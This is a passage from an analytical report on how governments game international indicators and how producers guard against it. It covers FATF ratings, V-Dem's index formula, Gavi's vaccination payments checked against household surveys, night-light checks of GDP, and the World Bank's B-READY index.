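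The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because FATF updated the technical ratings when a country fixed its laws after an evaluation but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. On the recommendation on assessing risk, 42 percent of members of regional bodies had a good rating at the time of their evaluation, and about 70 percent had one after follow-up. The matching effectiveness figure stayed at 19 percent because nobody had measured it again. Some of the laws may have begun to work since then. FATF notes that many governments had adopted their risk assessments too late to act on them. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed one within the year before the assessors came. Some were surely preparing for the inspection, but a deadline can also prompt work that is useful afterwards.

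Effectiveness ratings are expert judgements about practice, so they are not pure outcome indicators either. Since a country must demonstrate its effectiveness to the assessors, much of the evidence presumably comes from its own authorities, and a government with skilled officials may present an average system well. But a country cannot earn a good rating just by passing a new law. Under the rules of that round, FATF could place a country under special review, however good its laws were, if it was rated low on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate on nine with at least two of them low.

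FATF began a new round of evaluations in 2024 under a revised method, with a shorter cycle, more weight on a country's main risks, and follow-up meant to focus on results. Belgium was one of the first countries to receive a report, in December 2025. It had reformed its laws since its 2015 evaluation, and FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) found them largely in line with the standards. ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025) reports that Belgium was compliant or largely compliant on 33 of the 40 recommendations, but only moderately effective on nine of the 11 outcomes.

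Other countries have done better. FATF's ratings table of May 2026 also includes Austria, Italy, Latvia, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore. Across the first six outcomes, these six and Belgium earned 24 good ratings out of 42, and none of the seven received a low rating. The share of good ratings was 57 percent, compared with 21 percent in the previous round, but seven countries are too few to show a trend.

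### Adding or multiplying

A producer that has both kinds of indicator must still decide how to combine them. The plain averages in Doing Business let a country make up for slow courts with quick registration.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with its headquarters at the University of Gothenburg, uses a formula that makes this less rewarding. Its electoral democracy index has five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (E), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (X). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula, which averages a product and a weighted sum:

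index = ½ × (E × S × C × A × X) + ½ × (E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

Every component is necessary in the product, which is zero if any component is zero. The reasoning is that a universal right to vote means little when opponents cannot run. In the sum, strength in one area can partly offset weakness in another. Coppedge and colleagues saw good arguments for both views and gave them equal weight. Within the sum, elected officials and suffrage each count half as much as each of the other three components, because a country can score well on them by meeting formal criteria.

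Suppose all adults in a country can vote and voters choose the officials, but the elections are rigged and the government harasses critics. The country might score 1 each for elected officials and suffrage, 0.3 for clean elections, and 0.4 each for association and expression. The product of these scores is 0.048 and their weighted sum is 0.525, so the index, which averages the two, is about 0.29. A plain average of the five scores would be 0.62.

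The formula also changes how much a reform raises the score. If only half of this country's adults could vote, for a suffrage score of 0.5, extending the vote to everyone would add about 0.04 to the index. Raising the clean elections score by the same amount, from 0.3 to 0.8, would add about 0.10. Under a plain average both reforms would add 0.10, and the government would have good reason to pick the easier one. The formula discounts formal rights only where other conditions undermine them. If the other three components each scored 0.9, the same extension of the vote would add about 0.21.

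However, multiplying the components also means that, in the freer country, a mistaken or corrupted rating of one component moves the index further than it would under a plain average. The formula does not protect the index if a government can influence the ratings of clean elections or free expression, most of which V-Dem derives from experts' answers.

Coppedge and colleagues found that the choice of formula makes little difference to how countries compare. Alternative versions, including purely additive and purely multiplicative ones, correlate with the official one at 0.94 to 0.99, because countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the rest. Gaming would weaken that pattern, since a government that improves only its formal institutions raises its score on those without raising the other components. The choice of formula would then matter most for countries that game the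 index, whose scores are the least trustworthy.

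## Checking official figures against independent surveys

To detect a false component, an index producer needs a data check, which is a second measure of the same quantity collected by people with no stake in the score. No formula for combining the components can reveal the error. Comparing firms' waiting times with those in Doing Business was a loose version of this check. Researchers have gone further with figures on health, schooling and growth, partly because they often knew when someone began to benefit from a higher number.

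### Why changes in the gap matter

Two measures of the same thing rarely agree, even when everyone is honest. To calculate vaccination coverage, a health ministry divides the doses its clinics report by its estimate of the number of infants in the country. A survey team visits a sample of homes, reads the children's vaccination cards and asks mothers about any doses missing from the cards. The ministry's figure will be too high if the last census missed many infants, and the survey's will be too low if mothers forget doses.

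Errors like these cancel out in a comparison over time, as long as they stay constant. Suppose a ministry reports 70 percent coverage for a vaccine while a survey finds 60, and a donor then starts paying for each reported vaccination. Five years later the ministry reports 85 and the survey finds 65, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 20. Some of that growth might come from an ageing census, which would distort the figures for every vaccine. A researcher can allow for this by looking at a vaccine that earns no payment. If its gap grew from 8 points to 12 over the same years:

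effect of the payment = (20 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 6 points

The calculation assumes that both gaps would have grown equally without the payment. It also cannot show whether a nurse, a district officer or a minister inflated the count.

### Twenty dollars a child

In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It took the numbers from the governments' own reports. Gavi later said its board chose official data because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen national data systems instead of building parallel ones.

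*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official vaccination coverage with household surveys in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The gap between the two grew significantly when countries took part in Gavi's payment scheme, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes over time common to all. By 2006 the 51 countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million, while the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

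The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) reports that 39 of the 51 countries overstated their gains and eight understated them. Of the 39, six reported about four times the gain that surveys showed, and ten reported more than twice. The gaps were especially wide in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Guinea, Liberia, Mali, Niger and Pakistan. Niger and Mali officially reported almost 100 percent coverage, while surveys put it closer to 50.

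Some of this had causes other than gaming. Worldwide, official coverage was already 12 points above the surveys when Gavi began and 16 points above by 2006, so most of the gap was older than the payments. Stephen Lim said his team did not know the exact cause, but suggested poor record-keeping in clinics or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. The eight countries that understated their gains were giving up money, which suggests error in at least some places.

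Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008 but disputed the findings. It suggested that surveys give lower figures because they depend on mothers' memories. Poor recall could explain a constant gap between survey and official figures, but it could explain a growing gap only if recall got worse as the payments began.

Gavi's *Immunisation Services Support (ISS) update*, which followed in early 2009, put the possible overpayment at only $30 million to $40 million, to eight countries. It objected that Lim's team had included two countries that never received a reward, had mixed start-up grants with reward payments, and had used a model to fill in many missing survey years. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of $140 million in overpayments. But Gavi reached its lower figure by comparing official reports with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency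 UNICEF. Those estimates start from governments' reports, so the comparison understates the problem. If a government reports 90 percent, a survey finds 60 and the agencies settle on 75, the comparison shows only half the discrepancy.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, ran a stricter test using 91 surveys from 41 African countries and a comparison with measles vaccination, for which Gavi paid no such reward. After 2000, the official figures for the rewarded vaccine diverged from the surveys by 4.6 percent, and by 2.3 percent more than the measles figures did. About half of the divergence therefore remains after the comparison with measles. This could understate the payment's effect, since a clinic that exaggerates its figures for one vaccine may exaggerate everything on the same form. It could overstate the effect if mothers became worse at remembering a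 three-dose vaccine in particular, though it is hard to see why that would have happened in 2000.

*Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary of the work from the Center for Global Development, puts the overestimate of coverage at 5 percent. This is small beside Lim's figures, but because Gavi paid only for additional children, a small error in the total can be a large share of the increase.

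In March 2009 a group of outside experts advised Gavi to keep the scheme but calculate rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates. They also wanted rewards to depend partly on the proportion of children vaccinated, because in a growing population the number vaccinated can rise while coverage stays flat. Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries. Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009) reported that the researchers behind the study said their key finding remained unaddressed.

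The $20 scheme was defunct by 2014, when Gavi tightened the rules for its later performance payments. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, report that countries now had to conduct two household surveys every five years and explain any discrepancy in coverage above 5 percent. Fan and McQueston welcomed the new rules but were unsure whether they would make official data more accurate or only expose over-reporting.

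### School registers after free schooling

Sandefur and Glassman also compared official school enrolment figures with those from 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. Between one survey and the next, official enrolment rose by 12.9 points on average and surveyed enrolment by 9.8. Outside Africa, the official figures rose slightly less than the surveyed ones.

One suspected cause was a change in how governments paid for schools. While parents paid fees, a head teacher gained nothing from inventing pupils. Many governments then abolished fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil, so every extra name on the register brought in money. Schools may therefore have deceived the ministry, although the invented pupils would also have improved its official figures.

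| Country and period | Fees abolished | Official change (points) | Survey change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | 2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | 2003 | +16.9 | +1.9 |
| Ethiopia, 2000–2005 | 2002 | +21.6 | +12.0 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | 2001 | +36.9 | +38.1 |

Comparing official and survey figures for a single year can mislead. Kenya's official enrolment rate in 2003 was 74 percent, still below the survey's 79 percent, so anyone who looked only at that year would have thought the ministry was undercounting. In Tanzania, enrolment rose sharply after the government abolished fees, and the survey confirmed the increase. Per-pupil grants give schools a motive to exaggerate enrolment, but schools don't always exaggerate enough to distort the national figure.

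Across the whole sample, Sandefur and Glassman estimate that official enrolment growth outran survey growth by about 10 additional points after fees were abolished. The estimate is based on only 21 changes in enrolment in 14 countries and has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. When they compared levels instead of changes, the effect was about 5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

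A more basic difficulty is that registers and surveys may count different things. A register lists children who signed up, while household surveys usually ask whether a child attends. When school becomes free, more families may enrol a child who then seldom turns up. The register would then grow faster than attendance just as the grants began, even if schools invented no pupils. However, Kenya's case does not depend on this one survey. In *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues found no increase in public schools' net enrolment rate, because better-off pupils left for private schools as poorer ones came in.

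### Economic growth and night-time lights

Household surveys can be used to check parts of an official growth figure, though they can't measure a whole economy. In Tanzania in the early 2000s, official prices rose by 5.7 percent a year, while prices derived from household surveys rose by 9.8 percent. When Sandefur and Glassman used the survey prices, estimated annual growth in income per head fell from 4.2 percent to 1.8 percent. The official index had an urban bias and the survey prices reflected what poor people buy, so some of the difference may be real rather than an error.

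*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares reported GDP with the light satellites record at night, which statistics offices cannot edit. Economies that grow usually get brighter. Martinez estimated how much reported GDP rises for a given increase in light, and whether that rise depends on how authoritarian a country is. To use invented numbers, if 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies but 4 percent more in autocracies, the extra point is suspect. He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. True growth of 3 percent would then be reported as about 4 percent, and after twenty years the economy would look more than a fifth larger than it was.

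The main weakness of this method is that light is only a proxy for GDP. An economy that grows by pumping oil may add a lot of income and little light. If autocracies grow in such ways more often than democracies do, they will seem to exaggerate their growth even when their statisticians are honest. Martinez found that economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity did not explain the result, but controls cannot rule out every such difference.

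Martinez's better reply is that the discrepancy is larger when governments have more reason to inflate their figures. In an earlier version of the paper, he found that it grew in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid and so no longer gained from looking poor. A fixed feature of the economy would not produce that pattern. However, the method estimates an average for a type of regime, so it cannot show that a particular government inflated its figures in a particular year.

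Martinez also told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies seem to exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which nobody else measures, but leave trade figures alone because other parties can verify them. If that is right, data checks deter exaggeration as well as detecting it. They may also shift it to unchecked indicators, so an index producer that checks two of 40 indicators should expect exaggeration in the other 38.

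### What a check needs and how governments defeat it

People who check official figures need funding that the government being scored does not control, and some protection from retaliation. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* reports that the Soviet state executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. A milder government can cut a statistics office's budget or replace its chief statistician. A working group convened by the Center for Global Development and the African Population and Health Research Center recommended that national statistics offices work independently of the ministries whose figures they check.

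The survey also needs a sample drawn independently of the health ministry. If the ministry supplies the list of villages, it can leave out the worst ones and cite insecurity or bad roads. Suppose a fifth of children live in neglected districts where coverage is 30 percent, and coverage elsewhere is 80 percent. The true national figure is 70 percent, but a survey that skips those districts will find 80 percent and appear to confirm a ministry's claim of 80 percent. Some areas will sometimes be truly unreachable, so the producer should publish which areas the survey missed and how many people live there, and should not treat the result as a national figure.

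Sample size also limits how precisely surveys can check official figures. If sampling whole neighbourhoods doubles the variance, a survey of 1,000 children that finds 70 percent coverage has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. For a change between two such surveys, the margin is nearly 6 points. A threshold like Gavi's 5 percent would then catch large exaggerations but would also flag some honest countries. Larger samples cost more, which is one reason surveys cannot replace official records. In Tanzania, officials gather farming data from about 10,000 villages every year, while a national panel survey visits about 250 every two years. Sandefur and Glassman suggest larger surveys linked to facility visits, which could help show whose records are wrong.

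The official figures and the survey must use the same definition, down to the age of the children and the number of doses. Otherwise a government can blame any gap on method, often with some justification. Even honest surveys can be unreliable. WHO and UNICEF did not use a 2017–18 survey of the Democratic Republic of Congo because caregivers' recollections were inconsistent, according to *A Successful National and Multipartner Approach to Increase Immunization Coverage*. An index producer needs written criteria for rejecting a survey before it sees the results, or governments will lobby it to reject unfavourable surveys.

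Delay is probably the easiest way to defeat a check, because the government doesn't have to lie. It can hold up a permit or ask for more consultation until an election or an aid decision has passed. Researchers then have to estimate the missing years with a model, which the government can attack, much as Gavi criticised Lim's. Refusing access outright is more conspicuous, but it has the same result if the producer keeps publishing the official figure. Governments would lose points by stalling if surveys followed a fixed calendar and an official figure counted for less, or not at all, once the last survey was more than a set number of years old.

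### Who pays for the surveys

Many of these checks on health figures came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme funded by the United States. From 1984, it carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, using standard questionnaires and making the data available for free. Sandefur and Glassman used these surveys for their vaccination and school comparisons. National statistics agencies collected and owned the data, so the surveys were not fully independent of governments.

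The United States terminated the programme in January 2025. *Written evidence* to a committee of the British Parliament (Abdel Ghany, 2026) describes what followed. The US government cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was to run until 2029. The cancellation affected around 60 planned surveys, including surveys already under way in 25 countries. For months the website stayed up, but nobody could request data for a new project, and some researchers shared datasets without permission because they feared losing them.

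In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave $39 million to ICF, the contractor that had run the surveys, for work until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Together these sums are less than a fifth of the cancelled contract's value. The money keeps the existing data available and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Technical support, training and research on methods have ended except as part of that work. At the end of August 2026 the programme was still looking for donors and had no clear governance structure. A United Nations task force reportedly plans to publish long-term proposals in March 2027.

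The surveys had been largely independent of the governments they checked, but they depended on a single donor. Several funders with staggered commitments would be safer, since none could end the series alone. Abdel Ghany sees a strong case for making future surveys cheaper and country-led. That might help them outlast any one donor, but it would also give governments more control over the sample and timing. The UNICEF-supported Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, a comparable series, could fill some of the gaps. Where no survey takes place, a ministry's vaccination figures could grow less accurate for years before anyone had the data to notice.

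## B-READY, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business

The World Bank made a survey of firms part of the score in Business Ready (B-READY), its successor to Doing Business, instead of leaving outside researchers to use one as a check. The index covers the regulations and public services that affect a firm from registration to closure. The first edition, in October 2024, scored 50 economies, and the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) scored 101. The Bank promised a third edition, with 164 economies, by the end of 2026. In late November 2026, its website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

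### Pillars, topics and points

B-READY covers ten topics: business entry, business location, utility services, labour, financial services, international trade, taxation, dispute resolution, market competition and insolvency. The Bank scores each topic from 0 to 100 on three pillars. The regulatory framework pillar covers rules as written. The public services pillar covers what a government provides to help firms comply, such as online registration. The operational efficiency pillar covers how easily firms manage in practice, for example how long they wait for electricity. The 2025 edition also gives each country an overall score on each pillar.

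| Pillar | Main source | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | Experts | 66.3 | 36.0 | 80.7 (Czechia) |
| Public services | Experts | 54.0 | 15.5 | 80.2 (South Korea) |
| Operational efficiency | Firms, with some experts | 60.0 | 35.5 | 79.3 (Singapore) |

The Bank uses 21 expert questionnaires for each economy. Three to five lawyers, accountants, engineers or other specialists answer each one, and the Bank updates the answers every year. It collects data from firms through its Enterprise Surveys, which it expanded from 15 a year to about 60 and repeats every three years in each economy. These surveys randomly sample registered private firms with at least five employees, excluding those in farming and the extractive industries. Almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms contributed to the 2025 edition.

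Under the World Bank's *Business Ready Methodology Handbook* (2023), an indicator earns points for "firm flexibility" if it affects the costs or benefits of running a business, and for "social benefits" if it helps, for example, workers, consumers or the environment. Some indicators, such as clear tax provisions, earn both because they make compliance simpler and strengthen public trust. The points add up to a pillar score, and a topic's score is the plain average of its three pillar scores. In financial services, Azerbaijan scored 94.1 for its rules, 89.8 for public services and 77.5 for efficiency, according to AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services*. These scores average 87.1, while the official topic score reported in AZERTAC's *Azerbaijan Tops Financial Services Category in World Bank Business Ready Assessment* (2025) was 87.2,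 a difference that rounding could explain.

The Bank's main conclusion is that countries write good rules more readily than they deliver services or make compliance easy. That is plausible, but the averages in the table are weak evidence for it because points on different pillars are not the same unit. A more demanding checklist of services would have widened the gap even if no country had changed. The Bank also suggests that scores for rules vary less than scores for services because laws are easier to update. But efficiency scores vary slightly less than scores for rules, even though practice is surely no easier to update than law.

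### Old faults and new safeguards

On some Doing Business topics, one or two people supplied all of a country's answers. B-READY normally requires at least three experts for each questionnaire, or two in economies with under a million people, according to the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023). The Bank screens candidates for independence, impartiality and experience, and turns to public officials only when nobody in the private sector knows the answer. A minister who wants to influence the answers therefore has to pressure more people. However, three responses to each of the 21 questionnaires would make 63, and the 2025 edition had only about 50 experts per economy. Some of them probably completed several questionnaires, so a few well-known lawyers may still determine much of a country's score.

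Governments may complete the same questionnaires, but their answers do not count towards the score. If a government and the private experts disagree, Bank staff go back to the experts, who can revise their answers or stand by them. Ministries therefore can't set their own scores, but they can still bias them, because they have no reason to dispute an answer that is too generous. Suppose the experts wrongly withhold ten points and wrongly award ten others, so that the errors cancel out. If the ministry disputes only the ten it lost and the experts correct them, the country's score ends up ten points too high. Staff could counter this by also rechecking a random sample of undisputed answers.

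Officials can also meet the team to discuss methods and raise queries about data, but the World Bank specifies that these meetings take place "without modifying data". It shares a schedule of all bilateral meetings, which can show that a meeting took place but not what anyone asked for. It also permits "high-level interactions" at its Spring and Annual Meetings, which are closer to what happened in 2017, when Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president.

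Doing Business staff could change a figure after review without the system recording it or alerting management. For B-READY, the Bank promises clear approval protocols, a secure data system, and ethics and compliance functions within the team. It has also published its procedures in a Manual and Guide, so an employee can now point to a written rule when a manager breaks it. In the FAQ, the Bank says the data system protects against "cyberthreats and unforced errors", but authorised staff made the 2017 and 2019 alterations deliberately. Preventing such alterations requires a log of who made each late change and why, and an alert to someone outside the team's chain of command.

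For the 2026 edition, the Bank promised to publish revised questionnaires and scoring at the start of data collection. If it keeps that promise, no director can change the scoring late in the cycle, as Simeon Djankov did in 2019.

The Bank stresses publication of detailed data more than any other safeguard. In its press release for the first edition, *Implementation Gaps Hinder Business Climate in 50 Economies* (2024), it promised to publish the raw data, scores and calculations. Outsiders can now catch a wrong sum or an altered weight. But a recalculation starts from the published inputs, and in 2017 staff had changed the inputs. Anyone who had put China's altered figures through the formula would have got the published rank of 78th. To catch that kind of change, researchers need each expert's own answers. Without those, an expert might still notice that the published data differ from what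 he or she wrote.

Two other faults of Doing Business, early circulation of results and paid advice, persist in a sister project that applies B-READY's method to cities and regions within a country. According to the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2024), the project's staff share embargoed reports before publication with other Bank units, the government's coordinator, and the office of the executive director, who represents member states on the Bank's board. This does little harm if nobody can change the data by then. Governments can also pay for these studies through the Bank's Reimbursable Advisory Services, and they help choose the topics and cities. Paying for a study does not raise a government's score in the global index, but the unit that produces the studies reports to the same director as the global team and compares data with it. The same department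 therefore scores governments and is paid by some of them.

B-READY's safeguards are weakest against pressure from the Bank's own leaders, who applied it in 2017, according to WilmerHale. B-READY's staff work under the Bank's chief economist, whose department also produces the firm surveys, so the surveys are a check on governments but not on the Bank. The routine outside audits that WilmerHale recommended would be a stronger check on the Bank, provided the auditors could see the original answers.

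### A model law and nothing else

Suppose a government adopts a model law on registering companies and changes nothing else. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the business entry topic covers the quality of the rules, the availability of digital services and public information, and the time and cost of registering a firm. If the country scored 50 on each pillar before, and the law meets nearly every good practice on the Bank's list, its scores might change like this:

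| Business entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | 50 | 95 |
| Public services | 50 | 50 |
| Operational efficiency | 50 | 50 |
| Topic score | 50 | 65 |

If the ten topics count equally, the law raises the country's overall score for its rules by 4.5 points and the average of its three pillars by 1.5. In the 2025 edition, those averages ranged from 32.3 to 78.2 across 101 economies, or roughly half a point per place, so the law would move the country up about three places. A government that did the same in all ten topics would gain 15 points and pass about 30 countries, even if firms noticed no difference.

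If a government improved its laws but not its practice, its score for rules would still be accurate, because that score measures laws as written. The average would mislead anyone who took it as a description of what firms experience. Because it is a simple average, a higher score for law can fully offset a lower score for practice, although a government that only legislates cannot raise the other two-thirds of the score.

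A new law may raise the business entry score by more than this. Firms rarely have direct experience to report on registration or insolvency, so the Bank relies on experts alone for both topics. The time needed to register a firm is therefore an expert's estimate, as it was in Doing Business. If the model law sets a five-day limit and the experts report five days as the normal time, the efficiency score will rise too. An increase in that score from 50 to 70 would add almost 7 more points to the topic score.

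Firms report their own waits for electricity connections, so a new legal deadline doesn't improve the survey results until the waits get shorter. But new laws can affect scores sooner than changes in practice do, because experts report a new law within a year, while firms may not be surveyed again for three. Between surveys, a country's score could rise even as the service got much worse. The surveys behind the 2025 edition took place between December 2021 and March 2025, so some of its scores for practice were already several years old.

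Norman Loayza, the director in charge of B-READY, told fDi Intelligence that the index is so large and comprehensive that "gaming is nearly impossible". It has about 1,200 indicators, compared with 41 in the last Doing Business. If all of them counted equally, each would be worth less than a tenth of a point out of 100, so the small technical changes governments made under Doing Business would hardly be worth making. However, the indicators are spread over ten topics with three pillars each, which leaves about 40 per pillar of a topic, and one well-drafted statute can change dozens of those at once. Governments can see in the handbook which provisions earn points. The index's size therefore protects it much better against isolated tweaks than against a government that copies all of those provisions into law.

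The separate pillars at least show gaps between law and practice. Liveable Cities (2026) reports that the Philippines was in the top quarter of countries for its regulatory framework and the bottom fifth for efficiency. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that North Macedonia improved its rules between the two editions while its efficiency got worse. Gaming would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. The Bank refined its method between the editions and warns that changes in scores may reflect those refinements instead of reform.

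### The critics and the Bank's replies

Trade unions and campaign groups argue that B-READY is a rebrand. Joel Odigie of the African branch of the International Trade Union Confederation said at a public debate in October 2023 that the Bank had kept the same method for labour issues, and called the change "label washing" (Bretton Woods Project, *The B-Ready Project*, 2023). The Oakland Institute's *Be Ready to Further Corporate Exploitation* makes a similar charge and adds that American aid money granted for Doing Business was still paying for B-READY. The Bretton Woods Project's *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) complains that the Bank ignored demands for an independent evaluation.

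Loayza replied at the debate that Doing Business had viewed regulation from a single entrepreneur's perspective and had concentrated on removing burdens. B-READY also gives points for good regulation, public services and protection for workers, and he offered to defend it indicator by indicator. Asked about credibility, he said its governance was robust though not perfect. The Bank has the stronger argument on measurement, because the firm surveys and the points for regulation are substantial changes. The critics have a stronger case about the institution, since the Bank still scores and advises its own members.

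In an article republished by Asia Times, Fernanda Nicola and Dhaisy Paredes Guzman of American University welcome the public data but object to what the Bank measures. The Bank scores how fast commercial courts work and ignores whether judges are independent, so Hungary and Georgia do well, and both governments have used their scores as propaganda. On labour, a country gains points for having a minimum wage but loses points if that wage is high relative to income per head. Georgia scores near the top although it has not raised its minimum wage since 1999.

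Most of this is a dispute about values, but one of their objections is about gaming. The Bank asks lawyers what labour law requires and employers how it works in practice, but it doesn't ask workers. A government could therefore earn social benefit points for a protective law that it never enforces. Few employers would have a reason to complain, but a survey of workers would expose the lack of enforcement.

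The firm surveys also have limits, because a score based on few answers can change considerably between surveys by chance. The 2025 edition drew on about 570 firms per economy. If one in ten had recently applied for a building permit, the results on permits would rest on 57 firms. If 30 percent of those reported a long wait, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. In a small country with a sample of 150 firms, only 15 would have applied, and the margin would be about 23 points.

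The surveys also leave out unregistered firms, which can make up a large part of the economy in poor countries. The Bank acknowledges this but says that surveying them everywhere would be prohibitively expensive and that no established method exists, although it is testing one. Cost and difficulty also affected the choice of countries. Loayza said the Bank began with places where surveys were easy to carry out, unlike large economies such as the United States and China. Coverage has since grown quickly, and in October 2026 the World Bank reported that it had surveyed firms in 164 economies in a single cycle.

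### Ranks and reform programmes

The Bank does not publish an overall ranking. In 2023 it was still undecided on whether to produce an overall score, but it promised to avoid "excessive hype around economry rankings" and to emphasise each country's progress. The 2025 edition groups countries into fifths and names the leader on each pillar. However, some of its charts plot each country's average across the three pillars, and anyone with the published data can sort countries by that average.

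The World Bank doesn't publish an official overall rank, but governments and newspapers soon reported ranks. The head of the Philippine agency against red tape announced that the country had placed 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings* reported ranks within Africa. An overall rank can hide weaknesses. The Philippines' 53rd place sounds average, but the country was in the bottom fifth for efficiency. Withholding an official rank still helps somewhat, because Bank staff have no published rank to protect and can answer a government that dislikes one average by pointing to another. Governments still have a motive to climb the unofficial rankings, however.

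Some governments have begun to plan reforms around the results, as the World Bank hoped. The Bank promotes B-READY to policymakers as a "powerful tool" for reform. In Ghana, senior officials, business leaders and World Bank teams held a working session titled "B-READY Ghana 2026" to discuss bottlenecks and solutions, MyJoyOnline reports. *PHL TO 'DO MORE' AFTER 53RD RANK IN B-READY REPORT* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the Philippines' finance secretary promised deeper reforms after the country placed 53rd. He named implementation, service quality and operational efficiency as the priorities, and legislation alone does little to raise a country's score in two of these three areas. These plans and promises are not evidence of gaming or of benefits to firms.

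A Shanghai government website hosts a copy of the World Bank's 2023 B-READY handbook. Officials there have an obvious reason to read it, because Shanghai was one of the two cities that determined China's Doing Business score and the handbook has an annex on how to select a city. Hosting the handbook does not prove that anyone is reforming to raise a score. The 2025 edition of B-READY covered 101 economies, but not mainland China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. World Bank staff had altered the Doing Business data of four countries, and the 2025 edition included only one of them, Azerbaijan. The index has therefore not yet been tested on most of the governments that cared most openly about their old ranks.

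## V-Dem's independent experts and the model that combines them

V-Dem, the democracy research project, uses a statistical model to combine experts' differing answers to the same question into one figure, and it keeps the experts' names secret. At Doing Business, managers combined the answers at their own discretion. V-Dem's design makes it hard for a government to gain much by influencing one expert, but it protects much less against anything that pushes most of a country's experts in the same direction.

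### Five people working alone

V-Dem uses experts only for questions that call for judgement, such as how badly a government harasses journalists. Research assistants look up plain facts. For each judgement question, V-Dem aims for at least five coders per country and year, and usually recruits seven or more because some never finish. It groups the questions into about 15 surveys on topics such as elections, courts and the media. Few people know more than four of these topics well, so V-Dem has used an average of 38 coders per country over the years, according to Coppedge and colleagues.

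V-Dem began with lists of 100 to 200 possible coders for a typical country. It has since considered more than 30,000 people and recruited over 5,000, three-quarters of whom have doctorates. At least three of the five coders on a survey should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, which guards against a purely Western view. V-Dem makes exceptions where it can't find qualified locals who are independent of the regime, or where the work would put local coders at risk. It rejects anyone with close past or present ties to a party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank.

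V-Dem finds candidate coders through its managers, its academic network and existing coders. From 2019 to 2025 it also often advertised online. A government has some chance of planting a friendly academic through either route, although V-Dem's researchers review every candidate.

Each coder logs in under a random username, rates the country year by year, and states their confidence in each rating. Coders don't see each other's answers or discuss them with V-Dem's staff. At Freedom House, an American non-profit that also rates countries, experts review draft ratings in regional meetings. They can correct factual mistakes there, but one persuasive or compromised person can also change everyone's rating.

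V-Dem never discloses who its coders are, and it will neither confirm nor deny that a given person took part. One reason is that some governments might punish coders or their relatives, and nobody can predict which governments will become repressive later. Another is that international bodies use the data in ways that can affect a country's status, so some governments have a motive "to try to affect ratings". One drawback of secrecy is that a coder who lies risks no public embarrassment, and V-Dem pays too little for losing the job to be much of a threat.

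### From a perception to a score

One V-Dem question asks how free a country is from political killings. The answers run from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically, to 4, where there are no such killings. The answers in between use words like "mostly" and "somewhat", which leave room for interpretation. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem turns such answers into a score.

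The model starts from a true level of freedom from political killings, z, which nobody can observe directly. It lies on a continuous scale on which 0 is roughly the average for all countries and years. A coder perceives z with some error, and σ stands for the typical size of that coder's errors. The coder gives answer k if the perception falls between two personal thresholds, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. Strict coders have higher thresholds, so they give a lower answer to the same perception. The probability of answer k is then:

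P(k) = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. β is 1/σ, so it is large for a coder who makes small errors. Each γ is a threshold divided by σ, the coder's typical error. The first term is the probability that the coder's perception falls below the upper threshold, and the second is the probability that it falls below the lower one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that the perception falls between the two thresholds.

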